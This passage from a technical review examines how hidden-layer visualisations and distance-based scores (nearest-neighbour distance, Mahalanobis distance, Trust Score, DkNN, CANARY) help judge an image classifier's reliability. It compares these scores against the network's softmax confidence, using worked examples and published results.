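A dot's path through the layers might be informative too, but separate t-SNE runs put the same cluster in different places. Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad, in *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers* (2020), therefore computed the maps for several layers or training stages together. They minimised

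$$E = \lambda E_{\text{stress}} + (1-\lambda) E_{\text{alignment}}$$

The first term penalises differences between distances on a map and distances in the layer. The second penalises differences between one map and the average arrangement over all maps. Cantareira and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally. They used a field of arrows to summarise how the dots moved from map to map.

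Cantareira and colleagues used the same two kinds of network as Rauber and colleagues. On MNIST, the arrows between the perceptron's layers were faint, since the first layers had already separated the digits. They concluded that most of the network was unnecessary and trained one with a single hidden layer. Its accuracy was 98.5 percent, compared with 98.4 percent for the original four layers. On CIFAR-10, the arrows twisted back and forth, and the perceptron's accuracy was only 28 percent.

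Alignment can distort each map to make it resemble the others. Cantareira and colleagues noticed that MNIST digits looked well separated even before training, and acknowledged that alignment with the later maps contributes to this. They added that the separation persisted with very small values of $\lambda$. In the formula as printed, however, a small $\lambda$ gives alignment more weight, so this check can't rule out alignment as the explanation. Rauber and colleagues provide better evidence of separation before training, because they found good separation in an untrained network without using alignment.

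The arrows may be unreliable. In cell biology, *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023) examined arrows that are meant to show how cells develop and are computed from neighbours on a two-dimensional map. Changing the number of neighbours used to construct the map could make the arrows point in the wrong direction or add new paths. The data were not hidden representations, and Cantareira and colleagues computed their arrows differently, but both approaches involve reading movement from a two-dimensional map.

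*Activation atlases* replace the dots with pictures. To make one, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues passed a million ImageNet training images through a convolutional network called InceptionV1 (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, 2019). They used UMAP to map the activations for one randomly chosen patch of each image onto a plane. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and generated an image for each cell that would produce roughly that average. The atlas for a middle layer has areas for animal heads, fur, water and text.

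Carter and colleagues state that an atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled data. Each cell shows an average, so a rare activation pattern can disappear. The atlas also depends on the UMAP settings and grid size, and similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers. These limitations make an atlas poorly suited to judging a single image.

It did reveal a weakness of the classifier, though. Activations that supported "great white shark" resembled the red stitching of a baseball, and pasting a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale changed the classification to "great white shark". Carter and colleagues tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 images of the relevant class, and about two in five images switched to the intended wrong class. As with the house numbers, testing many images provided evidence for what the map had suggested.

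### Gaps that the hidden layer does not contain

Judging a classification's reliability from a map requires that distances on the map reflect distances in the hidden layer. Liu and colleagues tested t-SNE on 500 points drawn from two overlapping clouds. The data were already two-dimensional, so a perfect map could have copied them. t-SNE instead separated the clouds into two distinct clusters and moved the points from the overlap to the clusters' edges. With a perplexity of 5, it also broke the data into many small clusters that did not exist in the original.

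They then moved an extra point in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Between 47 and 48 percent of the way, its dot jumped from one cluster to the other. Their mathematical analysis explains why. When a dot is about equally similar to two distant clusters, the forces on it balance at the midpoint, but the slightest movement towards one cluster creates a net force in the same direction. A tiny difference in similarity therefore decides which cluster the dot joins.

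A map of the hidden representations of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 similarly placed photographs with ambiguous class probabilities in clean, separate clusters. Liu and colleagues also added pictures of textures, which the network had not seen in training, and some of them landed inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. In the hidden layer, these textures resembled both the CIFAR-10 pictures and the other textures, so it was still possible to detect there that they were unusual. With Li and colleagues' dogs, however, the network had already lost much of the difference between dogs and cats before the map was made.

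This distortion is especially harmful for judging single answers because it moves dots from the border areas, where Rauber and Pardo found many of the errors, into clusters that look safe.

Liu and colleagues flag such dots by shifting an input's hidden representation a fixed distance in six directions and recording the farthest its dot moves. In the three affected clusters, this *perturbation score* separated textures from CIFAR-10 pictures with an average AUROC of 0.75. Two established detectors of unusual data, kernel PCA and a one-class support vector machine, scored 0.70 and 0.41. An AUROC of 0.75 is moderate, and it measures how well the score detects unfamiliar pictures, not classification errors. Computing the exact score took 35 seconds per dot on a laptop. Approximating it and preselecting suspicious dots cut the average to 0.47 seconds.

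Other measures compare a dot's neighbours on the map with those of its hidden representation. According to *Efficient visualization of chemical space* (2026), *trustworthiness* measures how many false neighbours a map introduces, and *continuity* measures how many true neighbours it loses. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) describes software that lets users inspect distortion interactively, including accidental twists and tears in the map.

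Rauber and colleagues sensibly advise users to discard any part of a map that scores badly on measures of this kind, because a different starting layout can make the outliers in their own t-SNE maps appear or disappear. But to check one dot for false neighbours, a user has to find the input's true neighbours in the hidden layer. The user can then compare those neighbours' classes with the network's answer directly, and no longer needs the map to judge that answer.

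### What people see in the maps

Even an undistorted map is useful only if people read it correctly. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) lists 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP to check whether a network has learned the right features, and reports an informal test of this practice. Colleagues saw maps of four networks trained on MNIST, three with accuracy above 90 percent and one with about 70 percent. They picked out the bad network only about half the time, which suggests that good networks don't reliably produce better maps. Guessing would have succeeded a quarter of the time, so the maps did carry some information. Spotting one wrong answer among thousands of dots is presumably harder than spotting a bad network.

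*Emblaze* (2022) describes a more encouraging case, in which a user tried its tool for comparing several maps of the same data. The user studied a network's hidden representations of medical image patches by running UMAP five times with different random starting layouts. In one map, a dot lay apart from the others. After checking its nearest neighbours in all five maps, the user concluded that the patch was probably mislabelled normal tissue and that the network had represented it correctly. The user would probably have missed this with only one of the maps. The user also took groups of dots that stayed together in every map as a sign that the network represented those patches similarly.

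This is a single case without a comparison group, and the suspected mistake was in the label, not in the network's answer. Neither this case nor the test with the four networks measured whether people catch more misclassifications with a map than without one. To test this directly, researchers could show one group the network's answers with MSP and another group the same answers with MSP and a map, then count how many wrong answers and how many correct answers each group rejects.

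## Scores that compare a new input with the training data

An engineer needs only the reference set and a way to measure distance to find an input's true neighbours in a hidden layer. Researchers have proposed many scores that turn this comparison into one number. Some use only distance, while others also use the neighbours' classes. The scores also differ greatly in how much training data the engineer has to keep.

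A hidden layer with two units is enough to show how the scores behave. Suppose the training inputs in class A have the hidden vectors (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and those in class B have (4,4), (5,4) and (4,5). Three new inputs have the hidden vectors (1,1), right next to class A; (2.5,2), about halfway between the classes; and (10,10), beyond class B and far from all the training data. The network assigns the first two to A and the third to B.

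### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

The simplest score is the distance from the new vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. If $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored vector, the score is

$$r_k(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

and a large value means low trust. For a new input, the software computes the distance to every stored vector, sorts the distances and reads off the $k$-th. With $k=1$ the three points get 1, 2.5 and 7.8, so (10,10) looks by far the least trustworthy.

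For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the reference set has 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers each, so an exact search goes through 25.6 million numbers for each new input. Approximate search is much faster because it examines only promising candidates. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports that it takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images.

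Sun and colleagues tested the score on this network after scaling the penultimate vectors to length 1. They mixed the CIFAR-10 test images with images from five foreign sources, including house numbers, textures and photographs of places. They set the threshold so that 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 images passed. On average, 29 percent of the foreign images also passed, compared with 58 percent for MSP. The AUROC was 0.946 for the distance and 0.909 for MSP.

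These figures describe how well the score detects unfamiliar images, not how well it finds errors on ordinary inputs.

### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

The engineer can avoid storing every vector if a simple shape describes each class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assumed that the vectors of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, or normal distribution. Each class $c$ has its own mean $\mu_c$, but all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the activations spread and which of them rise and fall together. The score is

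$$M(x) = \max_c \, -\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

To prepare the Mahalanobis score, the engineer averages the hidden-layer vectors of each class, subtracts the class mean from each vector, and computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the differences. For a new input, the software calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance from its vector to each class mean and negates the smallest one. A score near zero means high trust.

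The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which the training vectors of a class vary little. In the example, the class means are (0.33, 0.33) and (4.33, 4.33), and the vectors of each class vary more at right angles to the line between the means than along it. A step of length 1 from a mean therefore gives a squared distance of 9 along this line but only 3 at right angles to it. Each of the six stored vectors has a squared distance of 2 from its own mean. The new points have squared distances of 8, 66.5 and 578 from the nearest mean, which ranks them in the same order as the distance to the nearest neighbour.

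Storing ten means and one covariance matrix for a layer of 512 units takes about 267,000 numbers, roughly a hundredth of the full reference set. *Igeood* (2022), a later paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, points out that the covariance matrix often has no inverse, for example when a unit's activation never changes. In that case engineers use a substitute called the pseudo-inverse.

Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason for the bell-shaped clouds. Apart from terms that are the same for every class, the logarithm of the density of class $c$ at a vector $\phi$ is minus half the squared distance, which expands to

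$$\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c \;-\; \tfrac12\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi$$

The last term doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels in the softmax step. The remaining terms form a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, just like a network's class scores. The cancelled term is the one that grows as an input moves away from the training data in any direction. A softmax classifier built from the example's two classes would give (10,10) a probability for B that rounds to 1, even though its squared distance to B's mean is 578.

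The argument shows that such clouds lead to a softmax classifier, but not that every softmax classifier has them in its hidden layer. Lee and colleagues supported the assumption by assigning each test image to the nearest class mean, which was about as accurate as the network's own output. Sun and colleagues later tested for normality and rejected the assumption for every class.

In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet with 34 layers and a DenseNet (another type of convolutional network) with 100 layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They then mixed in images from other collections. Besides MSP, they compared their score with ODIN, which computes MSP after slightly altering the input and rescaling the output. They also added two steps of their own. One alters each input slightly in the direction that improves its Mahalanobis score, which tends to help ordinary images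 more than foreign ones. The other computes the score at several layers and adds the results with learned weights. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the foreign images, the results were as follows:

| Score | AUROC | Foreign images detected when 95% of ordinary ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.899 | 32% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.939 | 55% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 87% |
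| Mahalanobis with altered inputs | 0.983 | 92% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 0.984 | 91% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 0.991 | 96% |

The plain distance beat MSP but not ODIN, so much of the method's success came from the additions. These also need tuning, and Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 images from the same foreign source used in the test. A user rarely knows where unfamiliar inputs will come from. When Lee and colleagues instead tuned the method on artificially altered versions of ordinary images, it still beat both rivals, but its score was sometimes much lower. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on house numbers fell from 0.984 to 0.844.

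The Mahalanobis score did worse in Sun and colleagues' comparison, in which no method used foreign images for training. Its AUROC was 0.978 for house numbers but only 0.696 for photographs of places, and its average of 0.865 was lower than MSP's. The two papers used different networks and differed in other details, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

Lee and colleagues also tested their score on adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly to cause a wrong answer. For one strong attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the score separated altered from unaltered images with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.822 for the best earlier detector. They did not test whether the score identifies ordinary CIFAR images that the network misclassifies.

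### Comparing the predicted class with the alternatives

Neither score depends on the network's answer. If the network in the example assigned (1,1) to class B, the nearest neighbour would still be 1 away and the squared Mahalanobis distance would still be 8. The input would look familiar even though the answer was almost certainly wrong.

The *Trust Score* of Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, takes the answer into account. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $H_c$ is the reference set of class $c$, it is

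$$\xi(x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq \hat y}\, d(x, H_c)}{d(x, H_{\hat y})}$$

where $d(x, H_c)$ is the distance to the nearest stored vector of class $c$. A value above 1 means that the predicted class is closer than any other.

Before computing this ratio, the engineer can clean the reference set. Within each class, the software measures the distance from every vector to its tenth nearest neighbour and discards a chosen share of the vectors with the largest distances, which may be outliers or labelling mistakes. Without this step, the example gives these results:

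| Hidden vector | Network's answer | Distance to nearest A | Distance to nearest B | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | A | 1.00 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| (2.5,2) | A | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| (10,10) | B | 13.45 | 7.81 | 1.72 |

If the network had assigned (1,1) to B, its Trust Score would have been 0.24, a clear warning. But (10,10) has a better Trust Score than (2.5,2), although it is 7.8 away from its nearest neighbour. The ratio shows how well the predicted class fits compared with the best alternative, while the raw distance shows whether any training input resembles the new one, so an input can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

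Very distant inputs do eventually get a poor Trust Score. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) proposes comparing distances to the classes because a point at infinity is about equally far from all of them. In the example, however, the ratio falls slowly and is still 1.04 at (100,100), where the nearest stored vector is 135 away.

The Trust Score requires storing the same vectors as the nearest-neighbour distance, except the discarded ones, and searching within every class for each new input. The cleaning step takes more computation because it requires finding the neighbours of every training vector, but it runs only once. For their larger data sets, Jiang and colleagues skipped the cleaning step and used PCA to reduce each vector to 20 numbers, which leaves a million numbers to store for CIFAR-10.

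Unlike Sun's and Lee's experiments, the Trust Score experiments tested whether the score could detect wrong answers on ordinary inputs. They measured how many of the answers ranked highest by Trust Score were right and how many of the lowest-ranked were wrong. On five small public tables of measurements, with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression as classifiers, the Trust Score consistently beat the classifier's own confidence. It also beat a ratio of the distances to the two nearest classes that ignored the classifier's answer. On a set of digits, the advantage shrank as a network's accuracy rose with training.

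These successes are weak evidence about hidden layers, since Jiang and colleagues measured the distances between the raw inputs. They used hidden layers only for images, with convolutional networks trained on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tried the class scores, the fully connected layer before them, and that layer reduced to 20 numbers. The Trust Score brought little or no improvement over the network's confidence, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100 as essentially negative. They also proved that under certain conditions a high Trust Score implies agreement with the best possible classifier, but this doesn't guarantee that the score will do better than the network's confidence.

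A year earlier, Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, had combined distances and classes in another way. Their score finds the $k$ nearest neighbours $h_1, \dots, h_k$ in the penultimate layer, with classes $y_1, \dots, y_k$, and gives each a weight that falls quickly with distance. The score is the share of the weight that belongs to the predicted class:

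$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,y_j=\hat y} e^{-\lVert \phi(x)-h_j\rVert}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\lVert \phi(x)-h_j\rVert}}$$

With $k=3$, (1,1) scores 1 because all three of its neighbours belong to A, and (10,10) scores 1 because all three of its neighbours belong to B. The vector (2.5,2) has two neighbours from A and one from B, and scores 0.65. The score is better described as a weighted vote of the neighbours than as an estimate of local density, Mandelbaum and Weinshall's term. Adding the same amount to every distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the score stays the same however empty the surroundings are.

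They tested it with a convolutional network on each of CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10 (a collection of photographs in ten classes). The three tasks were to tell right answers from wrong ones on ordinary inputs, to weight the votes of several networks, and to recognise images from unknown classes. They report clear improvements over MSP and two other confidence measures in all three.

Mandelbaum and Weinshall's score did better than the usual measures only when the network was trained slightly differently. In one version, they added a penalty that pulled images of the same class together in the penultimate layer and pushed images of different classes at least 25 units apart. In the other, they trained on adversarial images as well as ordinary ones. Networks trained either way were about as accurate as normally trained ones, but a user who has only a finished network can't apply either method.

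Mandelbaum and Weinshall also describe two ways to reduce the computation needed for the search. Comparing a new input with a million stored vectors of a thousand entries each would take about a billion multiplications. They found that 5 percent of the reference set was enough for the same performance, and approximate search can be at least ten times faster. They estimate that together these reduce the search to at most 5 million operations, no more than a small modern network uses to classify the image.

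### Counting disagreement in every layer

The scores so far mostly use the penultimate layer. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) proposed searching for neighbours in every layer, because a misclassification must arise somewhere between the input and the output. In an early layer, the neighbours of a misclassified image may still belong to the right class.

The method, DkNN for short, first finds the $k$ nearest training inputs in each layer. For a candidate class $j$, it then counts the neighbours in all layers that belong to a different class:

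$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\text{layers } \ell} \big|\{\, i \in N_\ell(x) : y_i \neq j \,\}\big|$$

Here $N_\ell(x)$ is the set of neighbours in layer $\ell$. Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer, so a four-layer network would have 300 neighbours in total, and $\alpha$ could range from 0 to 300.

Whether a count of 40 is high depends on the network and the task, so DkNN compares it with the counts for a *calibration set* of labelled examples kept out of training. For each class $j$, DkNN computes $p_j$, the share of calibration examples whose count for their true class is at least as high as the new input's count for $j$. DkNN chooses the class with the highest $p_j$, and that value is the prediction's credibility.

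Suppose the example network has a single hidden layer, $k$ is 3, and there are ten calibration examples. Six of them have no disagreeing neighbours, two have one, one has two and one has three. For (2.5,2), one neighbour disagrees with A and two disagree with B. Four of the ten calibration examples have a count of at least one, so $p_A$ is 0.4, and two have a count of at least two, so $p_B$ is 0.2. DkNN answers A with a credibility of 0.4. For (10,10), all three neighbours belong to B, so its credibility is 1. DkNN counts the neighbours' labels but ignores their distance, so it can flag a remote input only if the neighbours disagree with each other or with the neighbours in other layers.

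Using all layers requires a lot of storage. Early layers can have tens of thousands of activations. Storing even 10,000 activations for each of the 60,000 training images in MNIST takes 600 million numbers for one layer. Papernot and McDaniel made the search faster with *locality-sensitive hashing*, which sorts vectors into groups so that vectors pointing in similar directions tend to share a group. The software then searches only the groups that match the new input.

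They tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a set of photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. The calibration sets had 750 examples for MNIST and SVHN and 850 for GTSRB. Because DkNN chooses its own class, its answers can differ from the network's, but the accuracy was nearly the same:

| Images | Network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.6% |

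For ordinary test images, Papernot and McDaniel drew *reliability diagrams*, which sort the answers into bins by confidence and show the accuracy in each bin as a bar. If confidence is calibrated, the bars follow the diagonal. On all three data sets, the bars for MSP were closer to the diagonal than those for credibility. Papernot and McDaniel nevertheless favour credibility, pointing out that MSP was above 0.8 for almost every image, whereas credibility was spread over more of the range on SVHN, which has many images that are hard to classify.

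The diagonal is the wrong standard for credibility, which measures how unusual an input's disagreement count is, not the probability that the answer is right. DkNN misclassifies only 0.9 percent of MNIST images. Even if all these errors fell among the 5 percent of images with the lowest credibility, more than four in five answers in that group would be right. A better comparison would measure how well credibility ranks right answers above wrong ones, for example with AUROC, but the diagrams do not show this.

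High-credibility predictions helped to find mistakes in the test data. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images where DkNN's prediction had high credibility but differed from the label. In MNIST and SVHN, they found several that were clearly mislabelled, such as a 4 labelled as a 9, and others that were ambiguous. They found no such mistakes in GTSRB.

Papernot and McDaniel then turned to foreign and rotated images. They gave the MNIST network pictures of letters, gave the SVHN network CIFAR-10 photographs, and rotated the test images of both by 45 degrees. Average credibility and average MSP were as follows:

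| Network | Inputs | Credibility | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Credibility is lower than MSP in every row, but it was also lower for many ordinary SVHN images, so this alone does not make it a better detector. The averages don't show how much the values for ordinary and foreign inputs overlap.

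Papernot and McDaniel also tested adversarial images. After one attack on MNIST, the network classified only 0.7 percent of the altered images correctly, but DkNN classified 94.4 percent correctly because many neighbours in the early layers still belonged to the original class. Against another attack, DkNN classified only 16.8 percent correctly. An attacker who knows about DkNN can also target the first layer, so that all later layers receive misleading activations. Such attacks changed DkNN's answer for 19.6 percent of MNIST images and 70 percent of SVHN images. They add that many of the altered images had become ambiguous to people too.

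Neighbours can also help a person judge an answer in a way that a number alone does not. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a ResNet trained on ImageNet had classified as "basketball". The ten nearest training images of that class all showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the answer changed to "racket" and the nearest images showed tennis players on grass. A user who sees such neighbours can guess that the network relied on the ball and the background, and can reject the answer.

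### Which layer and how many neighbours

The best layer to use depends on what the score is meant to detect. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues often detected foreign and adversarial images better from earlier layers than from the last hidden layer. A plausible reason is that early layers hold more detail about textures and colours, which can differ between image sources even when the final layers represent the objects similarly. For detecting wrong answers on ordinary images, Jiang and colleagues found little difference between the layers they tried, all of which were near the output.

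DkNN avoids choosing a layer by giving all layers equal weight, but the early layers are noisy. Papernot and McDaniel counted the different classes among the 75 neighbours of traffic-sign images and found more classes in the early layers than in the late ones, even for unaltered images. A disagreement in an early layer is therefore weaker evidence of an error than the same disagreement in the last layer. A demonstration in Papernot and Frosst's *How to know when machine learning does not know* shows that, as an adversarial alteration grows, the neighbours change to the wrong class first in the output layer and only afterwards in the layers before it. The early layers can therefore still provide evidence that an image is adversarial, but they may provide no evidence of an error when an ordinary image resembles the wrong class.

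The choice of $k$, the number of neighbours, is also a compromise. With $k=1$, a single mislabelled or unusual training example can make a new input look familiar. If $k$ is too large, the search extends into other clusters. In the example, the third nearest neighbour of (1,1) is 1.41 away, but the fourth belongs to class B and is 4.24 away, so with $k=4$ a safe input looks remote. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. In 2026, Shin and Kim used the 100th nearest neighbour within the predicted class for ImageNet. The best $k$ depends on how many stored vectors each class has, so these values are not interchangeable.

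Shin and Kim compared nearest-neighbour distance for failure prediction with scores that model each class as a normal distribution. They first removed the 512 directions with the most variation from each penultimate-layer vector. In some networks, including ViT-B/16, the remaining data in each class was close to normally distributed. In others, including several convolutional networks, extreme values were much more common, and the score worked less well with a separate covariance matrix for each class than with a shared one. Nearest-neighbour distance was never far behind the best alternative, and it was the best where extreme values were common. This is a good reason to prefer it when nobody has checked the shape of the clusters and there is enough storage.

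### Scaling the vectors and using the classes

Sun and colleagues divide every vector by its length before measuring distances:

$$z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

They found that the nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly with the unscaled vectors of a normally trained network, and they consider scaling essential. The squared distance between two scaled vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so their search returns the same neighbours as DkNN's search by angle.

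Scaling can also remove information that a user needs. In the example, (1,1), (4,4) and (10,10) point in the same direction, so scaling turns them into the same vector. The remote point gets a distance of zero, and so does (1,1), whose nearest neighbour now belongs to the wrong class. Scaling does less damage in real hidden layers, which have hundreds of dimensions and classes that usually differ in direction. But *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022), which predicts errors from the network's output and the distances to the nearest neighbours in every class, reports that ordinary distance worked better than the angle. It is therefore worth testing distances with and without scaling on the network in question, using the kind of failure that the user wants to catch.

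Training affects the result as much as scaling does. When Sun and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network with a *contrastive* method, which pulls images of the same class together in the hidden layer, the average AUROC for foreign images rose from 0.946 to 0.979. Mandelbaum and Weinshall's extra penalty also pulls images of the same class together. Both findings suggest that a poor result from a distance score may come from how the network arranges its classes rather than from the formula.

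The two goals differ most clearly in how useful class labels are. Labels add little when detecting foreign inputs. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) replaced Lee and colleagues' class means with a single mean for all the training data and did almost as well. An image from a foreign source can be far from the training data as a whole, in which case it doesn't matter which class is nearest.

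Using labels affects failure prediction more than any other choice Shin and Kim examined. On ViT-B/16, comparing an input only with training images of its predicted class, instead of with all training images, raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. The choice of distance formula changed it by 1.5 points and the choice of directions by 2.1. Shin and Kim also remove from the reference set every training image that the network misclassified, so that an error doesn't look typical merely because the network made the same error on training images.

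Most of the gain from class labels disappears when the user combines the distance with MSP, which already reflects how well the network separates the classes. On ordinary ImageNet images, the gain shrinks to about 0.2 points. Labels matter more on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are difficult for classifiers. There, a distance to the predicted class still improved on MSP for every network Shin and Kim tested, while a distance to the whole training set helped less and worsened the ranking of ViT-B/16's answers.

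## Tests against the network's own output confidence

MSP requires no extra computation, because the network produces it with every answer. A distance score requires a stored reference set and a search, so it is worth using only if it ranks answers by reliability better than MSP does, or if combining the two improves the ranking. Many of the successes of distance scores are on unfamiliar images, where MSP is fairly weak. MSP is much harder to beat on ordinary misclassifications.

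### One protocol for rival methods

Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from several research fields on the same task, ranking a classifier's right answers above its wrong ones. They used six image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, iWildCam (wildlife camera photographs), CAMELYON-17 (microscope images of tissue) and BREEDS (ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad classes). For each collection, they trained a convolutional network and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet.

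The tests used ordinary images and, depending on the collection, images that differed from the training data. Some of these showed a new variety of a familiar class, such as an unfamiliar type of ape. Others had one of 15 types of corruption, such as noise or blur, at one of five strengths. A third group showed classes absent from the training data. The tests with new classes excluded familiar-class images that the network misclassified, so a score only had to rank correctly classified images above images of new classes.

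The only distance score in the comparison was the Mahalanobis distance, measured in the ViT's hidden layer. A selection of the AUROC results for that network shows where it worked:

| Collection | Test | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Ordinary images | 0.865 | 0.677 |
| BREEDS | Ordinary images | 0.943 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images | 0.949 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images | 0.928 | 0.861 |
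| BREEDS | New kinds of familiar classes | 0.782 | 0.634 |
| CIFAR-100 | New kinds of familiar classes | 0.818 | 0.576 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes from another collection | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| SVHN | Digits left out of training | 0.938 | 0.973 |

MSP had a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance in all twelve tests without new classes, often by a wide margin. The Mahalanobis distance did better in most tests with new classes, though not in the one on iWildCam. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tested beat simple softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures.

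This is limited evidence about hidden layers in general. The comparison included neither the nearest-neighbour distance nor the Trust Score, and its version of the Mahalanobis distance ignores which class the network predicted. It also tested that distance as a replacement for MSP, not as an addition to it.

### What MSP leaves out

An addition can help only if the hidden layer contains information about errors that MSP lacks. Shin and Kim's argument that it could starts from the one direction in which MSP rises fastest. Differentiating the softmax formula gives that direction:

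$$\nabla_\phi\, p_m = p_m\Big(w_m - \sum_c p_c\, w_c\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the predicted class and $w_c$ is the row of $W$ for class $c$. The direction is the predicted class's row minus the probability-weighted average of all the rows.

The direction differs from one input to the next, so the 767 dimensions at right angles to it in ViT-B/16, which MSP ignores, differ too. The linear step in this network can preserve the whole hidden representation, because it turns 768 activations into 1,000 class scores. MSP loses information by reducing those scores to one number. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 2,048 activations, must already lose some information at the linear step. ResNet-50 benefits very little from a hidden-layer score, as the results below show, whereas it would benefit more than the other networks if the number of neglected directions mattered most. Most of those directions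 therefore probably have nothing to do with errors.

To find out which variation is useful, Shin and Kim ran a factorial experiment that varied the directions, the distance formula and the use of class labels separately. They found that MSP already provides most of the gain from class labels, which they call *conditional redundancy*. Training has already aligned the last linear layer with the directions that separate the classes, so a distance dominated by class separation largely repeats what MSP measures.

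The choice of directions to remove mattered little for a nearest-neighbour distance. Shin and Kim compared PCA, an ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder for removing the main variation, and the AUROC values were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. A sparse autoencoder, which describes each input with its own small selection of units, scored about 2 points lower. Shin and Kim's explanation is that two images of the same class can activate different units, so what remains after reconstruction differs for reasons unrelated to the class, and the class clusters loosen.

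Another of their tests shows that a score can carry information about errors and still make results worse when combined with another score. They measured how badly a kernel version of PCA reconstructed the whole hidden representation. Alone, this score had an AUROC between about 0.68 and 0.75. Combining it with MSP did worse than MSP alone in six of eight cases, by up to 0.027.

### Combining a class distance with MSP

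The method that came out of this experiment is called CANARY. It works with a finished network and requires no further training. The engineer first collects the training images that the network classified correctly and runs PCA on their penultimate-layer vectors. With $\mu$ as the mean vector and the 512 directions of greatest variation as the columns of $V$, the part of a hidden representation that remains after removing those directions is

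$$r(x) = (I - VV^\top)(\phi(x)-\mu)$$

In ViT-B/16, this residual has 256 dimensions. The software measures the distance $d(x)$ from a new input's residual to the 100th nearest residual among the training images of the predicted class.

A distance and a probability have different scales, so the next step turns both into percentiles. The engineer computes $d$ for a set of correctly classified validation images. The new input's typicality $s_r$ is the share of those images that have a larger distance, and $s_m$ is the share that have a lower MSP. The combined score is

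$$S = w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

Shin and Kim choose the weight $w$ using unaltered validation images. They split the images in half, find the weight with the best AUROC on one half, check it on the other, and average the results over five random splits.

Suppose two answers have almost the same MSP, with percentiles of 0.50 and 0.52. The first input has a typicality of 0.50, but the second has only 0.01, so 99 percent of correctly classified images lie closer to their class. MSP alone ranks the second answer higher. With $w=0.95$, the weight for ViT-B/16, the combined scores are −0.69 and −0.85, so the first answer ranks higher. The distance still has little effect for ViT-B/16, where a drop in typicality from 0.50 to 0.01 lowers the combined score as much as a drop in MSP percentile from 0.50 to 0.41. For EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network with a weight of 0.70, the same drop in typicality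 is equivalent to a drop in MSP percentile from 0.50 to about 0.09.

Removing the main directions seems to matter less than the argument about redundancy suggests. When Shin and Kim varied the share of directions they removed from none to 90 percent, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five main networks. On the transformer Swin-B, where CANARY improves AUROC by 0.0079, the change was below 0.001 over a range that also started from zero. They explain that adding MSP absorbs whatever the main directions contribute. If so, a neighbour distance in the complete hidden layer would do nearly as well, and the engineer could skip PCA except to save storage.

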